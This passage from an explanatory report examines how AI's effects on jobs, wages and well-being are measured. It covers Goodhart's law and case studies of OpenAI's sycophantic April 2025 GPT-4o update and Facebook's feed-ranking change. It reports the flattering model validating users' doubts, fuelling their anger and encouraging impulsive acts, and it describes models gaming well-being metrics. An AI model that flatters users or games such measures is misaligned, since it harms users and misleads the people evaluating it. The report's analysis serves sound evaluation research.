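| Banque de France | Young people in more and less exposed occupations | Permanent hires | Larger fall in exposed occupations |
| Banque de France | Firms with intensive AI use and other firms | Total employment | No significant difference |
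| Mehdi and Frenette | Canadian workers in more and less exposed occupations | Number employed | General growth |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers with and without employers' encouragement | Earnings and hours | Almost no change |

These results conflict less than the headlines do, because hiring can fall sharply without much change in headcount if fewer people leave. Suppose some French firms have 1,000 young employees in exposed jobs, and 300 join and 300 leave each year. If hiring falls by 28% and departures by 23%, 216 join and 231 leave, so after a year the firms have only 15 fewer young employees, a fall of 1.5%. Their total staff, most of whom are older, would change by an even smaller percentage. But 84 fewer young people a year get a permanent job there, and some current employees may be staying in jobs they dislike because they can't find another.

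Comparing employment at firms with and without AI can also mislead. If a firm without AI stops hiring because it loses customers to a competitor with AI, employment may suffer at both firms, and the comparison will understate the damage. If the firm with AI instead grows by taking the other's customers, the comparison will make AI look good for employment even if the total number of jobs stays the same. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that firms that adopt AI may differ from other firms in ways that affect hiring regardless of AI.

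A study based on résumés and job adverts, which AI World summarises, compared firms in this way. It covered 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms and counted firms as AI adopters if they advertised for staff to integrate AI. Adopters' junior hiring slowed sharply from early 2023, while their senior employment kept growing. The Danish study might have missed such a change because it followed existing workers' pay and hours, and its data ended in 2024, when AI was much less capable.

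The ADP sample contains more large firms and more exposed occupations than the American economy as a whole, and the gap for young workers is smaller in national surveys. National conditions can also hide an effect of AI or be mistaken for one. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that young people lost ground in exposed jobs as older workers gained, but links the overall fall in job adverts mainly to a weaker economy. Employers' explanations don't settle whether AI is the cause, because firms sometimes cite it as a cover for layoffs they make for other reasons, according to DG Trésor.

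Together, the studies make it likely that fewer young people in several countries are entering occupations exposed to AI, and plausible that AI is part of the reason. They give little support to the claim that AI had caused mass unemployment by mid-2026.

### Wages and the distribution of income

Average wages can rise even when nobody gets a raise. Suppose a firm has five juniors on $50,000 and five seniors on $100,000, so the average salary is $75,000. If two juniors leave and the firm uses AI instead of replacing them, the average for the remaining eight people is $81,250. Average pay would have risen 8% because the firm had cut two jobs for beginners. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for a raise by following the same workers over time or comparing pay within age groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at base pay separately and found that firms had changed how many young people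 they employed, not how much they paid them.

Average household income, like average life satisfaction, can rise while many people become worse off. Statistics offices can show this by publishing median income and the incomes of the poorest and richest tenths of households. They can also publish the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. But the labour share can stay constant while pay shifts from junior to senior workers.

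Researchers expect AI to increase both income and inequality. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that 55% of the studies they reviewed on income were mainly positive about AI's effects, while 57% of those on inequality were mainly negative. Like the review's figures on social cohesion, these largely reflect expectations. Attributing actual changes in income to AI would be harder than measuring them, because taxes, benefits, house prices and share prices also affect how income and wealth are distributed.

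### Workers' well-being

Economic and well-being data are most useful when they describe the same people. Germany's Socio-Economic Panel has asked many of the same people about their work, income, health and life satisfaction every year for decades. In *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (2025), Giuntella, König and Stella used the panel's data from 2000 to 2020 to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after AI began to spread. They found no significant harm to well-being or mental health in exposed occupations. Exposed workers' ratings of their own health improved slightly, especially among those without a degree, possibly because their jobs had become less physically demanding.

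When the researchers used workers' own reports of their exposure to AI, they found small negative effects on life and job satisfaction. Both results can be right, because a small harm to the minority who use AI would barely change an occupation's average. But workers who are unhappy with their jobs may notice and report new technology more, or their employers may have introduced AI during an unpopular reorganisation. An occupation-based measure avoids this problem, because a worker's mood can't change their occupation's exposure score. It also includes colleagues who don't use AI but fear it will replace them.

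The study's data end before ChatGPT, so the AI they cover was mostly older software, and Germany protects employees better than many countries do. The study is therefore better evidence about how much the choice of exposure measure matters than about how chatbots affect workers today.

Well-being can rise or fall without a change in income. A translator might keep the same salary but spend the day correcting machine translations, and no longer enjoy the work. An office worker whose employer lets staff leave an hour early because of AI would gain time with their children but no extra pay. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but becomes a delivery driver would count as employed in either job. Earnings data alone would not show the first two changes, and employment data alone would not show the third.

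In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) argue that productivity, engagement and financial return are only proxies for whether people's lives go well. They propose "Return on Flourishing", which compares an AI system's effect on well-being with its costs and risks, relative to what would have happened without it. They would also limit losses in any one area, so that a company couldn't use higher output to excuse serious damage to its workers' health. They have not yet validated the idea in a field trial or decided how much weight to give each part of well-being. Employers could already adopt the simplest part by surveying their staff, with a baseline and a comparison group, as the IEEE standard recommends.

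### Whether economic outcomes measure alignment

Suppose two hospitals buy the same model for writing patient notes. One uses the time saved to let nurses spend longer with patients, and the other cuts its nursing staff. The model behaves identically in both, so it seems wrong to call it better aligned in the first. *AI Behavioral Science* points out that AI's final effect on wages and employment depends on where the economy needs labor and on the many knock-on effects of displacing workers. A government's decision to raise interest rates or pay for retraining could affect both more than anything a developer does to its model.

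This is a good reason not to rank models by the unemployment rate. But people encounter a model as part of a product that someone has designed, sold and deployed. Luna Carmeno and colleagues describe AI's impacts as the result of interactions among models, organisations and institutions. If alignment means acting in accordance with the interests of the people affected, an evaluation of the hospital's system has to include how the hospital uses it. An evaluation that left this out would attribute the nurses' job losses only to the economy.

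Researchers can partly separate the effects of a hospital's decisions from the effects of the AI developer's work. To test the hospital's decisions, a hospital group could give all its wards the same model and randomly choose which wards use the saved time for patient care and which take on more patients. To test the developer's work, it could keep the rules for staff the same and vary the model. Neither experiment would capture effects on people at other employers.

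Developers also make some deployment choices themselves, such as whether a product finishes a task alone or asks the user to take part, and whether to advertise it to employers as help for their staff or a replacement for them. The American finding that young people's employment fell mainly where AI did tasks for its users makes these choices worth studying, but it doesn't show that a different design would have saved the jobs. Some tasks may be easier to hand over to AI, and an employer that wants to cut costs could use even a product designed to help staff to get the same work from fewer people.

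## Checking the measures and the effects of optimising them

If a hospital group gave some wards a new model and the nurses' answers to a well-being questionnaire changed, the model might not have affected their well-being. The questionnaire might not measure well-being, the nurses might have started to judge their jobs by a different standard, or something other than the model might have caused the change. Even if the score does track well-being, it can stop doing so once a developer trains its models to raise it.

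### Two constructs measured in two ways

Scores on two questionnaires can correlate because the constructs are related, or because some people give high ratings whatever the question. To distinguish these explanations, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 that researchers measure at least two constructs, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations.

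Suppose a team studies trust and loneliness among users of a companion app. It measures trust with a questionnaire and by how often people follow the app's advice. It measures loneliness with a questionnaire and by how little time people spend talking with others, as recorded by their phones. Ignoring minus signs, good measures might give these made-up correlations:

| | Trust: questionnaire | Trust: behaviour | Loneliness: questionnaire |
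|---|---|---|---|
| Trust: behaviour | 0.50 | | |
| Loneliness: questionnaire | 0.20 | 0.05 | |
| Loneliness: behaviour | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The correlations of 0.50 and 0.45 should be the highest, because each is between two measures of the same construct. Correlations between trust and loneliness should be low, though they may be slightly higher when both are measured by the same method. If the trust and loneliness questionnaires correlated at 0.60, the team would have to suspect that both mainly measured how people fill in questionnaires.

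A trust questionnaire should be more closely related to trusting behaviour than to loneliness, but published results don't fit this pattern well. Sun and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between questionnaires on trust and loneliness, while Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25 between reported trust and following advice. This isn't a proper test, because the studies used different scales and participants, and lonely people may really trust AI less.

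Noise lowers correlations, and researchers can correct for it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the trust questionnaire had a reliability of 0.9 and the behavioural measure 0.5, correcting for unreliability would raise the correlation between them from 0.25 to 0.25 / √(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.37. This is still low, partly because the behavioural measure records reliance, which isn't the same as trust, just as isolation isn't the same as loneliness.

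Behavioural data are also hard to collect. In *Feasibility of Using a Wearable Device to Identify Loneliness Among Older Adults*, researchers planned to compare the time people spent in conversation with how lonely they felt in each six-hour period over two weeks. They had to abandon the comparison because too few periods had both recordings and answers. *Objective risk and protective factors for momentary and daily loneliness* cites a study that detected loneliness from phones, watches and rings with up to 82% accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often people were lonely. If they were lonely 20% of the time, a program that always answered "not lonely" would be right 80% of the time.

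### Stability over time and across groups

The 20-item loneliness scale in *Modeling social interaction dynamics measured with smartphone sensors* had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93. Alpha measures how well the items agree with one another on one occasion, so it doesn't show whether people would get the same score a fortnight later. To find out, researchers question the same people twice, leaving enough time for them to forget their answers but not enough for their lives to change much. If r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, a change in one person's score is unlikely to be noise only if it is larger than:

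smallest reliable change = 1.96 × standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − r))

Scores in that study had a standard deviation of 0.58. If r were 0.8, the smallest reliable change would be 0.72 points on a scale from 1 to 4. A company that sent a warning whenever a user's loneliness score rose by half a point would often be reacting to noise. The same scale could still detect a much smaller change in the average of a thousand users, because random errors mostly cancel out.

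A measure also has to work the same way in the groups being compared. As with comparisons between countries, researchers can look for individual questions that one group answers differently than its other answers would suggest. Suppose users and non-users of a companion app give the same answers to most questions about loneliness, but users are much less likely to say they lack companionship. The users may be counting the chatbot as a companion, and the researchers should report that question separately. This check won't work if the app has changed how people answer all the questions.

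### When people's standards change

People who talk with a chatbot that always agrees with them may come to expect more of their friends. This could explain why flattery lowered social satisfaction in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked with a flattering chatbot expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort (by 0.18 standard deviations).

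The researchers also tested whether the chatbot had simply turned people against those they had quarrelled with. In a study of 1,099 people, they found no increase in blame after one conversation. It therefore remains plausible that people's standards rose, but they didn't measure those standards directly.

Anchoring vignettes could do so. These are fixed descriptions that people rate alongside their own lives, like the imaginary symptom checker that could make countries' trust ratings comparable. For example: "Ana sees her friends twice a month. They help her when she is ill but often misunderstand her." If someone's rating of Ana's friendships changes, their standard has probably changed, because Ana's friendships haven't. Records of behaviour provide another check. In this made-up example, three people rate friendships from 0 to 10, a year apart:

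| Own friendships | Ana's friendships | Evenings with friends each month | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, then 6 | 6, then 6 | 6, then 3 | The friendships have got worse |
| 8, then 6 | 6, then 4 | 6, then 6 | The person expects more of friends |
| 8, then 8 | 6, then 8 | 6, then 3 | The person expects less, which hides a loss |

An ordinary survey would show no problem with the third person and would not distinguish between the first two, though only the first has lost time with friends.

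Vignettes work only if people judge Ana by the standard they apply to themselves and picture the same situation each time. Someone who has grown used to a companion chatbot may imagine that Ana has one too. A change in standards can also itself be a harm. If a chatbot makes someone dissatisfied with friends they used to enjoy, adjusting the score for that change would hide the harm. Researchers should therefore publish both the original and adjusted ratings.

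### Linking an outcome to one model

Even a real change in someone's life may have little to do with a particular model. People use several companies' chatbots, and Denton and colleagues point out that many other personal and social influences affect them at the same time.

Models also change during a study. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. OpenAI began replacing the April 2025 version within days of releasing it, so a panel surveyed every four months could hardly have measured that version's effects.

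The same model could affect people differently in two apps, because its behaviour also depends on the product around it. OpenAI first reduced the April version's flattery by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

| Design | What it can link to an outcome | Main weakness |
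|---|---|---|
| Randomly assign people to fixed model versions in the same app | The model version | The developer must keep each version available and unchanged |
| Randomly assign people to variants of a model that differ in one behaviour | That behaviour | The variants may be more extreme than real products |
| Give an update to a random group of users first | The whole update | Companies may not wait long enough to see slow effects |
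| Compare users before and after an update for everyone | The update, if nothing else changed | News, seasons and other products also affect people |
| Ask people how much they use AI | AI use in general | Answers combine many models and products |

Only the design with fixed versions reliably links an outcome to one model version. A gradual release can also do this if nothing except the model changes. The trial of flattery used variants of one model with identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, so it tested flattery rather than GPT-4o as a whole.

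A company could separate a model's effects from those of a product feature by randomly assigning users to the old or new model, with memory on or off. If dependence rose only among people who had both the new model and memory, testing either change by itself would have missed the increase.

### Goodhart's law

Once developers have a valid measure, they will want to improve their scores on it, but doing so can destroy the measure's value. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

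They analyse a simple model in which:

score = true benefit + error

Suppose a developer makes 100 versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the highest score. That version probably benefits users more than average, but it probably also had a lucky error. If benefit and error are independent and both follow bell curves, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the expected result:

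expected gain in benefit = gain in score × variance of benefit / (variance of benefit + variance of error)

If benefit and error each have a standard deviation of 1 point, scores have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41, and the best of 100 versions will score about 3.5 points above average. Since the two variances are equal, only half of this gain is benefit, so users of that version can expect to be about 1.8 points better off.

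The result can be much worse if a few versions have very large errors in their scores, because testing more versions makes it more likely that one of these will win. Suppose one version in a hundred flatters its users, which raises its average score by 6 points but lowers its average benefit by 2. If the developer tests ten versions, there is a 90% chance that none of them flatters, and the winner will then make users about 1.1 points better off. If the developer tests 1,000, about ten will flatter, and one of these will almost certainly win and leave users about 0.9 points worse off.

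El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome of optimising a measure depends on how common extreme errors are. With bell-curve errors, the correlation between score and benefit weakens very slowly among the top scorers. If extreme errors are common enough, that correlation can become negative. As a rough guide for such cases, they suggest that when a score has a correlation of 0.9 with the true goal, selecting less than the top 49% may be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, which is far higher than any well-being questionnaire achieves.

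Random error is only one way a measure can fail. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified. A developer can select for lucky errors, or push a measure to extremes where it no longer tracks the goal. A developer can also raise something that accompanies well-being without causing it, for example by training a chatbot to get users to say thank you. Finally, other people can manipulate the measure for their own ends.

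Optimising an imperfect measure doesn't always do harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes cases in which the measure and the true goal are no longer correlated among the highest scores, but the goal still reaches its maximum. Developers therefore need to check the goal itself, as far as they can, as well as whether the correlation has weakened.

### OpenAI's flattering update

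The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made several changes, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that users' ratings probably made the flattery worse.

The model did well on most of OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. It completed the release on 25 April. The model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

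A larger user test might not have helped. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

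In its account, OpenAI is candid about its mistakes but doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. To do that, the company would have had to train the same update without the ratings and compare the two models. The account also doesn't include measurements of what happened to users' relationships or health.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts in people's feeds. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that Facebook would favour posts from friends and family and posts likely to start conversations. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that interacting with people was better for well-being than passively watching videos, and expected people to spend less time on the site.

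Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal company documents to report that Facebook then gave a like 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text 5 points, and a significant comment 30 points, with adjustments for how closely people were connected. Without those adjustments, a baby photo with 40 likes and two significant comments would earn 100 points, while a post that started an argument, with 5 likes and 20 significant comments, would earn 605.

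Publishers and political parties noticed the effects of the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had shifted their posts from half negative to 80% negative. Facebook's data scientists warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. The change also had benefits, since users found posts from close connections more meaningful. It also slowed a decline in comments, which was one of the company's less publicised aims.

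The parties and publishers had their own reasons to blame Facebook, and a company spokesman said that political divisions were growing long before social media. *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* (Shaw, 2025) offers more systematic evidence from Facebook's data on links shared between 2017 and 2019. After the change, the feed became much more likely to show people links shared by those with similar politics, and engagement moved from reliable mainstream news outlets to less reliable ones. The paper is a draft, and its conclusions hold only if nothing else caused these shifts.

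Facebook later corrected parts of the measure. It had originally given "angry" reactions five times the weight of a like, and Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* reports that it eventually cut this to zero. In spring 2020 it reduced the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, but only for political and health content. When staff who believed the measure was doing harm proposed extending the reduction to other content, Zuckerberg protected the measure, saying the company wouldn't make the change if there was "a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions.

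### Training on long-term well-being

After withdrawing its update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) go further and propose that companies offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Days or weeks after a conversation, users who agreed would answer questions such as whether they regretted a decision or had made progress towards a goal.

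They suggest three kinds of training signal. The first takes the fewest resources and scores each reply for behaviours that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping a user see another person's perspective. The second takes more and uses a separate model, trained to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third takes the most and compares whole conversations by their later outcomes. The first two still depend on follow-up data, because researchers have to check that these signals predict what happens to people.

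Critics object that such data are slow and noisy. A person's life satisfaction next month depends far more on work, money and health than on one chatbot reply, so it is nearly useless for judging that reply. The data are more useful for comparing whole models. If two versions differ in their effect on well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, a company needs about 1,570 answers per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one user in ten responds, it would have to ask about 15,700 people per version, which a large company could easily do. But the users who respond may not be typical, and the company would have to wait for the results before releasing the model.

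Privacy is a harder problem, since the most useful follow-up questions concern people's marriages, illnesses and regrets. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies should collect as little as possible, and only from people who opt in. They add that companies already train on engagement and ratings, which can also affect people's lives, and that nobody audits this. That is a fair criticism of current practice, but it doesn't make it safe to store users' answers about such private matters.

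A company that trains for well-being also has to decide what well-being is. To avoid paternalism, Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether the model acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. A coach would have to explain its objections, and the user could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues admit that the default setting and the names of the modes still influence what people choose.

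Others would change the product instead of the training, for example by adding reminders to take breaks. Anderson and colleagues respond that such features will keep conflicting with a model trained to win approval. OpenAI's experience partly supports both sides, because editing the system prompt quickly reduced the flattery, but the company still had to replace the model.

Reports of well-being are also subject to Goodhart's law. A chatbot could raise users' satisfaction with their friendships by persuading them to expect less, like the third person in the table above. It could also encourage users to remember their decisions favourably, or drive away those who would have given the worst answers. Anderson and colleagues propose limiting the damage by training for several goals at once and setting explicit bounds on manipulation and unjustified agreement, but they present no experiment showing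 that this works. For now, there is a much better case for using delayed reports to choose between a few finished models than for training directly on them, because a few comparisons leave less opportunity for the measure's flaws to be exploited.

### Keeping some measures for audit

A developer can keep some measures out of training and use them only to check the result. For example, it might train on ratings and short-term reports, and have an outside body measure loneliness, time with friends and vignette ratings. The two sets should use different methods, since a chatbot that has learned to improve people's answers to one questionnaire may also improve their answers to a similar one.

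The drawback is that developers learn less from information they can't use freely. If an audit shows that a model makes teenagers lonelier, the developer has to respond, so the audit measure unavoidably influences the next model. The amount of influence matters. Suppose a harmful model has a 10% chance of passing an audit by luck. If the developer makes small changes and resubmits it each time, the chance that it passes at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. Auditors can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts, replacing some of the questions and reporting only whether the model passed.

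Auditors also need the power to stop a release. Facebook didn't rely only on its main target. Its data scientists also surveyed users in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists internal documents that include further surveys of how users responded to changes in the main target. OpenAI had warnings from its expert testers. Both companies gave these warnings less weight than the numbers they were trying to raise.

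OpenAI has since said it will block a release because of problems such as sycophancy even when user tests look good. Anderson and colleagues recommend that companies rerun the same well-being evaluations after every major update and publish whether the model has become more flattering or more withholding. Some of those evaluations should stay secret until after the release, or developers will soon train for them too.
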